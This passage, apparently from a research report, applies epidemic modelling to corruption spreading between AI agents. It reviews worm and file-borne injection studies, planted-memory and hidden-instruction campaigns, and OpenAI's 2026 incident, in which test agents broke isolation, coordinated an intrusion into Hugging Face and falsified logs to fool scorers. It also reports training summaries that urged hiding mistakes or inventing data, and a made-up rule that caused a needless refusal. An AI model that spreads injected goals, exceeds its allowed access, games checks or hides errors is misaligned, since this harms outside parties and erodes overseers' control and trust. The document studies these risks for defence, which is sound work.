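A model that almost never starts a prohibited action may still continue one that looks like work in progress. A lab that tested only clean agents on ordinary tasks would miss this. The difference between the last two columns also suggests that how often a model refuses direct requests is a poor guide to what it accepts from other agents. The individual percentages are rough because there were only 20 scenarios, each run once.

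In the simplest case, according to Wu and colleagues, R is the number of handovers an affected session makes in its lifetime multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour. At 40% adoption, a session would need more than 2.5 handovers to keep the behaviour spreading, and at 95% just over one. The benchmark isn't enough to estimate R, because it counts executed harm after a single handover and doesn't test whether the recipient would store the behaviour or pass it on. The inherited work also came from a model modified to refuse less. When the researchers handed over only part of that work, harm fell to 0–20%, so the result also depends on how much one agent normally gives the next.

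Agents can come into contact through channels nobody intended. Wu and colleagues checked 14 set-ups for testing agents and found that two supposedly separate runs of a coding agent could exchange data over a default network. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. An estimate of the contact rate that includes only approved channels may therefore be too low.

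*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas, some harmless and some harmful, that agents adopt in ordinary conversation and then promote to others. In a team of six coding agents, one agent started with an idea, and the researchers checked the others' memory files at the end. When the first agent could message everyone, harmless ideas spread on nearly every model tested. An idea about AI dominating humans spread on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

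Adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who would have to pass the idea on. The full-team result therefore came largely from one persistent agent talking to everyone, rather than from agents passing the idea along. A lab that only counted the corrupted agents at the end could mistake one kind of spread for the other.

The same researchers also ran chains of up to ten hops, in which each agent briefly met the next, then lost its conversation and kept only its files. They note that an idea passed on with probability p at each meeting tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others. Some ideas survived all ten hops nearly intact. Others spread just as well, but their content changed. For example, a message about the rights of AI systems became a general invitation to treat other minds as real. A lab that searched for the original wording would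 have concluded that the outbreak was dying out, even though the number of affected agents was not falling.

A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune in these experiments, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*, where the most specific one reduced the attack's success from 65% to 37%. The two studies used different models and kinds of message. The attacks in *AgentWorm* could also approach each target up to three times, which raised their success by 8 to 24 percentage points. The chance of adoption measured in one encounter may therefore underestimate the chance for agents that meet repeatedly.

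### A projection for 40,000 agents

Epidemiologists often use compartment models to get from single encounters to a whole population. These models divide the population into groups, such as susceptible and infected, and specify how fast members move between them. Wu and colleagues propose four groups: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. In their version, a session that has recovered can be affected again.

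*AgentWorm* divides agents into only two groups, susceptible and infected. Its inputs come from 2,250 trials on five models. A trial counted as a success if the target stored the corruption, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The projection assumes 40,000 agents, each meeting five others per cycle, so one infected agent produces 2.0 to 4.2 new ones per cycle.

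The share of corrupted agents levels off at 95–97% if operators clean 5% of carriers per cycle, and at 37–58% even if they clean half. With Minimax-M2.5 and the 5% cleaning rate, the share gets close to its final level in seven or eight cycles.

The study labels its figures of 2.0 to 4.2 as R₀, the usual symbol for R in a fully susceptible population, but they cover one cycle rather than a carrier's lifetime. With 5% of carriers cleaned each cycle, the study's own conversion gives a lifetime figure of 21 to 32, which is very high. These values depend as much on the contact rate, which the study assumes, as on the success rate, which it measured. With one contact per cycle instead of five, and half of the carriers cleaned each cycle, the outbreak dies out.

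The projection may understate how often agents pass corruption on. It uses the 40% rate at which all three steps succeed, but an agent can pass corruption on without acting on it, and Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials. The projection's other simplifications probably matter more and make it overstate spread. *AgentWorm* notes that real channels carry far more traffic and that people may notice odd requests, so it expects slower spread and a lower success rate per hop in practice.

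The model also assumes that a carrier is equally likely to meet any other agent, which epidemiologists call uniform mixing. But a worker's agent normally reads files from the same few colleagues.

### Spread through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, published in September 2026, replaces random meetings with simulated office and household life. Its main experiment has 36 workflows, each with 3 to 12 people and lasting 10 to 20 time steps. People's assistants can't message one another, and corruption spreads only when one assistant reads a file another has written. Each run starts with one corrupted file. The researchers ran every workflow twice on each of four models.

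Depth is measured in hops. At hop 1, the original file corrupts an assistant; at hop 2, something that assistant wrote corrupts a second assistant, and so on. The table gives the share of assistants that took on the attacker's goal, followed by the share of runs that reached each hop.

| Model | Assistants corrupted | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
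| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

These goals included harmless preferences as well as dangerous instructions. When the researchers used only security-critical goals, such as weakening a firewall, the share of runs in which the corruption reached hop 4 fell to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 11% for Kimi-K2.6, 19% for GPT-OSS-120B and 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

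The raw shares understate how far a chain could go, because many chains ended only when the workflow did. These chains are right-censored, which means they stay in the data but are marked as unfinished. The study treats a chain as censored if every assistant was already corrupted when the run ended, or if the chain's last hop came within three time steps of the end.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medical trials, corrects for this by counting only genuine stops. Suppose that 50 chains reach hop 2 and 20 of them go no further, 15 because the workflow ended. The raw continuation rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Kaplan–Meier counts five stops among 50 chains, which gives 90%, and multiplies such rates from hop to hop:

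S(h) = S(1) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₕ₋₁/nₕ₋₁)

where S(h) is the share of chains that reach hop h, nⱼ the number that reached hop j, and dⱼ the number that genuinely stopped there.

The correction matters most for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 65 of 69 chains were censored. With the correction, an estimated 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains and 73% of GPT-OSS-120B chains were still going at hop 7. The fitted chance of continuing at each hop, assumed constant, was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At Luna's rate, the number of surviving chains halves about every two hops.

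The method assumes that a censored chain would have continued like the others. This is a strong assumption when nearly every chain is censored, and an even stronger one when a chain ended because no clean assistants were left. The 0.98 figure describes spread in a workflow that keeps supplying new readers.

The continuation rate is the chance that a chain reaches at least one more assistant, whereas R is the number of assistants each carrier corrupts. If every carrier corrupted exactly one other assistant, the continuation rate would be 1, but the number of newly corrupted assistants would stay the same at each step.

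In Matsuoka's terms, contact and delivery limited the spread, while adoption and persistence were high. A clean assistant that read a corrupted file usually took on the goal, in 69% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% for Kimi-K2.6, 94% for GPT-OSS-120B and 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It then showed no measurable loss of what it had stored over 15 time steps. But only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read were corrupted, depending on the model, partly because carriers often left the corruption out of what they wrote. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the goal in 83–86% of new files, and the other two models did so about half as often.

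### A few carriers do most of the spreading

The small workflows run out of uncompromised assistants too soon to show an outbreak's full course, so the researchers built three larger ones, with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps, and started each with three corrupted files. They ran each model once per workflow, for 12 runs in all, and traced every new carrier back to its most likely source.

| Model | Assistants corrupted | R, carriers up to step 15 | R, steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
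|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The early values of R are based on only 19 to 30 carriers per model. The value for Kimi-K2.6 includes one assistant that corrupted 19 others, and without it R would be about 1.4 rather than 2.1. There is no good reason to think that Kimi-K2.6 spreads corruption faster than the other models.

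Carriers also spread the corruption unevenly, which such averages don't show. Of the 318 carriers in these runs, 53% corrupted nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. This is partly due to timing, because assistants corrupted near the end had little chance to pass anything on. Among those corrupted by step 30, 43% corrupted nobody and the most active 20% caused 62% of the transmissions. Chance also explains part of the unevenness. The number of assistants each GPT-5.6 Luna carrier corrupted varied no more than chance would produce, yet the most active 20% of its carriers still caused 49% of the transmissions.

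The dispersion parameter k measures the remaining unevenness in how many others each carrier can be expected to corrupt. This expected number follows a gamma distribution, and k is its shape parameter, just as the earlier k was for silent periods. A small k means that a few carriers do most of the spreading. For comparison, *Share-Borne AI Virus* puts k for SARS and COVID-19 at roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

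Uneven spread makes a single introduction more likely to fizzle out. In a branching model, where each carrier corrupts others independently, the chance q that the line of one carrier eventually dies out solves

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

Across all four models, early R was 1.66 and k was 0.79, which gives a single introduction a 64% chance of dying out. If every carrier had the same expected number of transmissions, that chance would be 33%. Uneven spread gives little protection against repeated introductions, however, because the chance that ten separate introductions all die out is about 1%.

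The large runs fit this pattern. In 10 of the 12, more than half of all carriers traced back to just one of the three starting files. Finding a few carriers with no onward spread therefore doesn't show that R is below 1, because the next carrier might be the one whose files all the other assistants read.

An assistant's number of readers affected when it became a carrier and how many others it corrupted, but hardly changed its own risk of being corrupted. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few ended up corrupted. The three carriers that corrupted the most others were each the most widely read assistant in their run, so widely read files are an obvious candidate for screening.

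### Outbreaks that stop and start again

Most corrupted files that infected a reader did so soon after being written, with a median delay of three time steps, but some took far longer. One file on DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept corrupting new readers for 41 steps, and 22 of the 30 carriers in that run traced back to it. In another run, one starting assistant read its corrupted file without taking on the goal, but three others later read the same file and did. Those three and the assistants they corrupted made up 25 of that run's 28 carriers.

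A lineage of corruption can also start spreading again after it seems to have ended. In one run on GPT-OSS-120B, a lineage produced no new carriers for 23 steps and then corrupted five more assistants, because its files were still in use. The branching model does not capture this, because it treats a lineage as dead once its carriers stop spreading it. A quiet period is poor evidence that an outbreak is over unless the lab knows that nobody will open the old files.

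A carrier's active lifetime also includes the time its files keep spreading the compromise. If a lab cleans a carrier's memory on day 10, other agents may still copy a template it wrote until day 60. The carrier then keeps contributing to R for 50 days after the cleaning, and the template may corrupt it again. The invented R of 0.9 for detection after 10 days applies only if the lab withdraws the carrier's files at the same time.

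### Why the simulated outbreak grew in a straight line

In the large file-sharing runs, the number of carriers grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, whereas *AgentWorm* projects exponential growth. With GPT-5.6 Luna, each new carrier took two to three steps.

Under uniform mixing, each carrier keeps meeting new agents chosen at random from the whole population. As long as most agents are clean, 2,000 carriers produce twice as many new carriers per day as 1,000 do, so the number of carriers grows exponentially. Growth slows only when clean agents become scarce across the population.

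In the file-sharing runs, each assistant had three to nine sharing partners, many of them in the same social circle. Once a carrier has corrupted all its partners, its later files reach no new assistants. Only carriers that still have clean partners can spread the compromise further, and the number of these carriers can stay about the same while the total number of corrupted assistants grows. The timetable also limits the spread, because users set about 190 tasks over 60 steps, roughly three per step, however many assistants are corrupted.

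*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives two explanations for the straight line: limited exchange of files, and R falling below 1 as clean assistants run out. If the limit comes from who shares with whom, growth could stay slow even among a million agents. But if growth was limited because a group of 30 was running out of clean assistants, the compromise could spread exponentially through a fleet of a million for a long time before slowing.

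The runs are too small to show whether the number of carriers grows exponentially or linearly. Going from 3 carriers to 30 takes only 3.3 doublings. With the early R of 1.66 and the typical generation interval of 10 steps, exponential growth would take about 45 steps, while linear growth of one new carrier every two steps would take 54. Two curves this close are hard to tell apart in a dozen runs, especially since any outbreak slows down near the end.

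For forecasts, the difference is enormous. Suppose that the fleet has 1,000 carriers today and gains 100 on the first day.

| Days from now | Growing by 10% a day | Gaining 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,950 | 1,700 |
| 30 | 17,400 | 4,000 |
| 60 | 304,000 | 7,000 |

After a week the two forecasts are about 15% apart, which is probably less than the error in the count. After 60 days they differ by a factor of more than 40, although the exponential figure would in practice be somewhat lower as clean agents ran out. The growth pattern also affects estimates of how many carriers remain silent. With straight-line growth, the number of carriers would rise only fourfold during a 30-day silent period, not 17-fold as calculated earlier.

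A lab could track the number of new carriers per existing carrier. If that ratio falls while most of the fleet is still clean, the spread is probably local, and an exponential forecast will be too high. A straight-line forecast could be too low, because one popular template or shared message board can speed up growth by connecting groups that previously had no contact.

### From simulation to a real fleet

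The measured rates come from attacks that researchers had tuned to spread. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an automated search improved the attack on each model until it reliably reached a second assistant, which took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The search on Grok 4.6 ended early, after 571 runs, because of cost, with about 20% of attempts reaching a second assistant. The R of 1.3 for Luna therefore describes an attack that had already been refined until it spread reliably. A typical injected instruction would spread less, and one that arose by accident would probably spread even less.

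The main attack also had outside help in keeping its text intact from one assistant to the next. Without that help, in a test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a modest search, the corruption reached 21% of assistants, and 30% of runs reached a second hop. The chance of continuing at each hop was 0.73.

The workflows also favoured spread. In the small ones, the starting file could eventually reach every assistant through handovers. The designers built the large ones so that outbreaks would neither die out nor saturate too easily, so an early R above 1 is partly a product of the design. The simulated users followed a fixed schedule and never asked a colleague about a strange paragraph in a report. A time step doesn't correspond to any number of hours or days, so the generation interval of 10 steps can't be used to forecast spread in calendar time.

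Even within the study, the share of assistants corrupted in a single small workflow ranged from none to all on GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, among workflows of similar intensity. Neither the size of the group nor the number of sharing partners predicted this share across the four models, so a lab can't work out its own company's R just from an organisation chart.

Every simulated population in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran on a single model, whereas real organisations often use several. If some agents are immune, meaning they never adopt the corruption, and contacts are evenly mixed, R falls in proportion to the share of agents that can still adopt it. With an early R of 1.66, about 40% of agents would have to be immune to bring R down to 1. With the lifetime values of 21 to 32 in *AgentWorm*, 95–97% would have to be immune. The required share would be lower if the immune agents were the ones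 whose files everyone reads, and higher if they all worked in the same department. Estimating R for a mixed fleet requires the full matrix, including how often each model adopts what the others write, and none of these studies measured that.

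## What have real incidents shown?

After a real incident, investigators have to use whatever records survive to work out when the corruption began and which agents it could reach. Researchers who run a simulation already know both. In the best-documented case so far, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some discovered they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages they all shared. They used the notes to exchange discoveries, login credentials and eventually plans, though no human had told them to attack anyone.

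This case only partly fits the definition of a latent compromise, because nobody planted a false memory. But it has dated events, a count of participants and an outside review, which is enough to analyze it as an epidemiologist would analyze an outbreak.

### The sequence of events

The dates below come mostly from the timestamped list in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to the shared store, the earliest such write that OpenAI has confirmed |
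| May 12 | An agent posts the first message, asking others for a missing file |
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders find the board but let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity brings the store down; OpenAI rebuilds it, which clears the board |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new board on the rebuilt store |
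| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity starts the investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and disables the board |

### Eleven days or sixty-eight?

Both ends of the dwell time are open to argument here. The table gives the number of days for each combination.

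| Counted from | Sighting around May 26 | Alert on June 27 | Outage inquiry on July 5 | Alert on July 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message, May 12 | 14 | 46 | 54 | 68 |
| New board, July 8 | | | | 11 |
| First breach of Hugging Face, July 11 | | | | 8 |

The 68-day figure treats the May and July boards as one outbreak. There is a good case for this, because the tendency to write the messages survived after the messages were gone. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July board ran on a model trained while the May board was in use, and training had probably made the idea of such a board more obvious to it. But an inspection of the rebuilt store on July 7 would have found no board, which favours the 11-day figure. The 68-day figure is better for a lab interested in the behaviour, and the 11-day figure is better for one interested in that particular store.

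Strictly speaking, neither figure is a carrier's dwell time. The reservoir lasted, but individual agents ran for hours or days, and none of them was compromised for 68 days.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a team saw the board in use in May, but that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the board or its significance. The June 27 alert is even harder to discount, because the responders correctly identified the board and the on-call staff then advised that the run need not stop.

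If the May sighting counts as detection, the dwell time was two weeks, and the remaining 54 days were a delay in responding. More sensitive monitoring would have done little to shorten that delay, but a rule about whom to tell might have removed most of it. Labs that keep records of such incidents should therefore record both the date someone first saw a signal and the date someone first tried to stop the problem.

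OpenAI removed the May board after about 54 days, as a side effect of repairing the store rather than because it had detected the board. The repair did not hold for long, which matters for judging clean-ups in general. The new board appeared less than three days after the rebuilt store came online. Among the new agents whose records outside reviewers later examined, the first had started work only about 19 hours before the board appeared.

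Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert went off two days later, but it concerned other activity inside OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI's current monitors read models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these evaluations. The company has since estimated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, so by about July 10, within two days of the new board's appearance. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitors during the investigation to recognise the behaviour seen in this incident, so they might take longer to catch something unfamiliar.

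### How many agents took part?

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices working with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the July board. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13 and that roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

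OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in these evaluations but redacted the exact number. The share that used the board would be about 6% if the total was 20,000 and about 1.3% if it was 90,000.

Either way, the result is the share of agents that took part at any point over five days. Epidemiologists call this an attack rate (a confusing term in this context), not a prevalence. Runs ended and new ones began throughout, so the share taking part at any given hour could be very different.

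Some agents were also more at risk than others. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent. Agents that were stuck and had time to spare looked for another way, and some of them found the board. A fleet of agents that book meetings would probably have a far lower attack rate.

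The number of participants grew quickly at first and then more slowly. Three hours after the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours, 76 had. Growing from one to 53 in three hours means doubling about every half hour. Over the next three hours, the doubling time was nearly six hours.

We would expect this pattern if many agents were already searching the same store when the board appeared. They found it almost at once, and later growth came only when more agents got stuck or OpenAI launched more of them, as it did on July 10 and 11. The closest comparison among diseases is probably cholera, which people catch from a shared well and put back into it. Since each agent read messages by many others, we can't attribute its recruitment to any one carrier or get a usable R from the curve of participants. Wijk and colleagues matched many messages to the agents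 that wrote and read them, which could be a starting point for an estimate, but they did not attempt one.

OpenAI dates the new board to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while the outside investigators put the first message on it at about 23:00. The agent that started the board spent about seven hours making test entries before it wrote to anyone, so the two times probably mark its first entry and its first message. The seven-hour difference hardly affects a dwell time of 11 days, but it greatly changes the estimated growth rate on the first evening.

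The end of the curve is also misleading, because the sharp fall in activity from July 12 could look like an outbreak running out of agents to recruit. A large fraction of the participants stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 that morning, and Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

As in the file-sharing simulations, a few agents had an outsized influence. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

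### Why 58% and over 90% are both right

The 700 attackers were about 58% of the 1,200 participants, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off quickly joined it. Those 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The overall share was lower because many of the other 667 or so had less chance to join, having finished their runs by then or arrived later. At most about a third of them took part.

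The 58% figure understates how readily agents joined because it includes agents that were no longer running. The 90% figure overstates it, because it describes agents that had already spent hours on a board largely devoted to cheating, and some of them may have joined only briefly. A lab can't use either figure to predict what a newly arrived agent would do.

Most of the agents involved joined within hours of one another. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved until one of them confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then climbed to over 90%, and hundreds of agents switched from other work on the same day. This is the closest recorded case to the broadcast trigger discussed earlier, in which a single message activates many carriers at once. A lab that had projected the number of attackers from the previous day's figures would have greatly underestimated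 it.

However, the agents had no dormant instruction for the message to trigger. The investigators had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined during the peak hour. It found that 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that would score their work. Another agent had assigned them or divided up the work in only 25 cases, and helping other agents was a reason in 21. These labels, which the investigators did not have time to check carefully, suggest that most of the agents had their own reasons to join.

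A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. Disease surveillance depends heavily on people who feel ill and go to a doctor. Here, some agents refused to take part and a few objected on the board, but their objections reached only other agents.

### What the count leaves out

The review covered events up to July 13, but agents kept using the board after that. Wijk and colleagues mention, but did not investigate, a later group of agents that rediscovered the board and took up a signing scheme from the earlier ones. Of the 5,855 files they identified in board entries running to July 19, 694 fall outside the week of July 7–13, as do 6,582 of about 82,000 entries they could not classify. Nearly all of these must be later, because OpenAI had wiped the store on July 6. Only about 0.6% of the clearly classified messages fall outside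 that week, so either the late agents mostly moved files or they wrote in forms that the classification missed.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. The material contained a key that the earlier agents had obtained six days before. This was a real case of a reservoir passing material to agents that had never been in contact with its source. Nobody has published how many agents were involved after July 13, so 1,200 is a minimum for the July board.

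The May board, which operated for almost eight weeks, is a bigger gap in the evidence. OpenAI preserved the old storage when it took the store offline, but neither of its two accounts includes the number of agents that used the board. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the wipe.

The investigators checked how much they had missed within their own week. Their early set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so it could miss activity without obvious signs. OpenAI repeated their check of this set and found that it contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. OpenAI then provided almost 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, chosen only because they mentioned the board. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. They traced 99 to an agent in their transcripts, though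 for six of these they could not find the exact action that produced the message.

One failure in 100 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, which supports their claim to have covered well over 95% of the agents' activity. The test misses any agent that read the board without posting, because such an agent leaves no message to trace.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had falsified the log to show a command or result that was not the real one, as practice for deceiving the automated scorer. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The count is a minimum because their search missed some known cases and skilful falsification would be harder to detect. The search relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators say they could not rule out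 deception by their own tools.

This finding is a problem for anyone estimating silent periods or dwell times. Medical records contain errors, but not ones introduced by the bacteria under study. If agents can alter the logs used to study them, a lab needs at least one record they can't alter.

### Goals from a board are not memories

OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another. In one case, an agent stopped because it recognised that an attack was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. This is adoption after exposure, as in the handover experiments by Wu and colleagues, except that nobody designed it.

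Two features of a latent compromise were missing. The agents acted on what they read within minutes or hours, so there was no silent period to measure. The corrupted text was also in a shared store, not in each agent's own memory, so an agent that never looked at the board was unaffected. Anything an agent had adopted was lost when its run ended, unless the agent had written it down.

The closest case to inherited memory was a handover between two agents. About ten hours after the main July board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The founder gave a file of notes to the new agent, which later became the coordinating agent mentioned above. The notes carried a project from one run to another, though the new agent read them straight away and followed them willingly.

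The incident is therefore good evidence about reservoirs, unplanned contact between agents and slow detection, but it can't show how likely a stored false memory is to activate or how long one stays dormant.

### Instructions in context summaries

OpenAI's training runs provide a closer match to corrupted memory. When a long task fills the text that a model can take in at once, the agent writes a summary and continues from it with a fresh context. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026), OpenAI published six reports on unexpected model behaviour on September 16, 2026, and two of them concern such summaries.

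One report covers a training run of an unreleased model, in which monitoring found 27 summaries containing instructions that resembled an attack, although no attacker was involved. OpenAI gave three examples. In the first, the model recognised in the next context that an alert was fake and ignored it. In the second, an invented persona had no visible effect and was missing from a later summary. In the third, a summary of a literature review contained a made-up rule that the answer must be under 30 words and use no tools or citations. The model followed this rule in the next context, giving a 23-word refusal and failing the task.

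The count is 27 summaries, but Popular AI's account gives no total for the run, so we can't calculate a rate, let alone a prevalence. We can't estimate a rate from the one activation in three examples either, since OpenAI presumably chose them to show different outcomes. The behaviour was certainly rare. When OpenAI had the model write the full summaries again, the instructions never came back, and when OpenAI restarted from the beginning of the suspicious text, they returned less than 1% of the time. A lab that tried to confirm such a case by repeating it would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

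The other report does give a rate. OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.15% of the summaries written during GPT-5.6 Sol's training for encouraging later contexts to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour. In one case, an agent that could not find historical data for a financial model proposed inventing some and mentioning this only if the user asked. According to OpenAI, later contexts often followed such instructions. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 0.27%, about an eighth as high.

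These are shares of summaries, and the share of affected tasks could be much larger. If a task goes through ten summaries and each independently has a 2.15% chance of being flagged, about 20% of such tasks would contain at least one flagged summary. If the flags cluster in a few tasks, the share could be close to 2%. The monitor's errors also matter, especially for the lower figure. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% of honest summaries, those errors would account for most of the 0.27%.

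Both figures describe training, where hiding a failure can earn a higher score, and Popular AI rightly warns against reading them as rates of deception in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They also provide little evidence about compromises that stay silent for a long time. The agent reads the summary as soon as its next context begins, so an instruction in it tends to take effect soon or get lost when the agent writes the next summary.

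### Posts and links

In early 2026, Simula Research Laboratory in Norway counted attempts to corrupt agents through posts on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. It found 506 posts with hidden instructions aimed at agents that read them, about 2.6% of the content it sampled.

The 2.6% figure is a share of posts, so it measures contamination of the reservoir, like the share of water samples that contain a pathogen. Estimating the number of carriers would require knowing how many agents read those posts, how many saved the instructions and how many were counted more than once. The 506 posts could have compromised thousands of agents or none. The number of posts also doesn't show how many attackers there were, because one account can write hundreds.

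Microsoft's security researchers studied a more commercial form of the problem. Some websites have a button that opens an AI assistant with a prompt to summarise the page. The prompt, which is contained in the button's link, can also include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

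Microsoft's count of prompts has no denominator of agents. It does show that ordinary businesses were trying to plant lasting recommendations. The resulting carriers would be very hard to notice, because a user who asks for advice and hears a company's name has no particular reason to suspect a planted memory. Estimating incidence would require the number of people who clicked such links and the share of their assistants that saved the instruction. To take invented figures, if 100,000 people clicked in those 60 days and 5% of their assistants saved the instruction, there would have been about 83 new carriers a day. With ten times as many clicks, there would have been about 830 a day and the same count of prompts.

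## How can the silent period be estimated from detected cases?

If a lab in the fleet example averaged the silent periods of the corrupted memories it had found, it would get 7.5 days, although the true mean is 30. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because most carriers with long silent periods are still silent and therefore missing from the records.

### Where the 7.5 days comes from

An agent whose corrupted memory first activates today after t silent days became a carrier t days ago. If the number of new carriers per day grows at a continuous rate r, the number t days ago was e^(−rt) times today's. With r = 0.1 per day, only about five agents became carriers 30 days ago for every 100 that do so today.

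In the waiting-time model, a silent period of t days has the probability density f(t) = λe^(−λt), where λ is 1/30 per day. Among today's activations, the density is proportional to this multiplied by the growth factor:

e^(−rt) × λe^(−λt) = λe^(−(λ + r)t)

The result is another exponential curve, but it falls at the rate λ + r instead of λ. Its mean is therefore

1/(λ + r) = 1/(1/30 + 0.1) = 7.5 days

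The median falls from 21 days to five. Yesterday's activations have the same average as today's, so averaging every case to date also gives 7.5 days. (Growth of exactly 10% from one day to the next corresponds to r = 0.095, which gives 7.8 days.)

The factor e^(−rt) applies to delays with any distribution, as Park, Sun and colleagues (2020) showed for exponentially growing epidemics in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*. *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology* uses the same formula with a negative r for a declining outbreak. The bias then reverses, because today's activations come from a time when there were more new carriers than now.

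| Daily change in new carriers (r) | Average silent period among current activations |
|---|---|
| +10% | 7.5 days |
| +5% | 12 days |
| +2% | 19 days |
| None | 30 days |
| −1% | 43 days |
| −2% | 75 days |

These averages apply once the trend has lasted for some time. If the number of new carriers falls by more than about 3.3% a day, the average never levels off and keeps rising as the outbreak ages. A lab that had just brought the spread under control would see recorded silent periods grow longer each month. It might conclude that attackers had switched to slower triggers, even though the memories behaved as before.

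The size of the bias also depends on how much silent periods vary. If every silent period lasted exactly 30 days, every recorded case would show 30 days, however fast the compromise grew. If silent periods followed a gamma distribution with a mean of 30 days and a standard deviation of 15, detected cases would average about 17 days. By contrast, the shortcut of dividing silent carriers by daily activations is least accurate when silent periods are all the same length.

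Errors in measured delays also bias estimates of the reproduction number, R. In *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018) simulated an outbreak resembling the West African Ebola epidemic and found that such biases could make estimates of R up to 20% too low. Park and colleagues found that earlier estimates of R for COVID-19 in China outside Hubei province had been too low by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

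### Dates known only to an interval

The dates have been treated as exact so far, but in practice the lab usually knows only that the corruption happened between two saved copies of the memory, which makes its date interval-censored. The lab may also know the activation date only to within a day or a week. The standard approach is to work out the probability of each case under a given distribution of silent periods, then choose the distribution that makes all the cases together most probable. The joint probability of the cases, as a function of the distribution, is called the likelihood.

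| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c₁, c₂ | Earliest and latest possible dates of corruption |
| s₁, s₂ | Earliest and latest possible dates of first activation |
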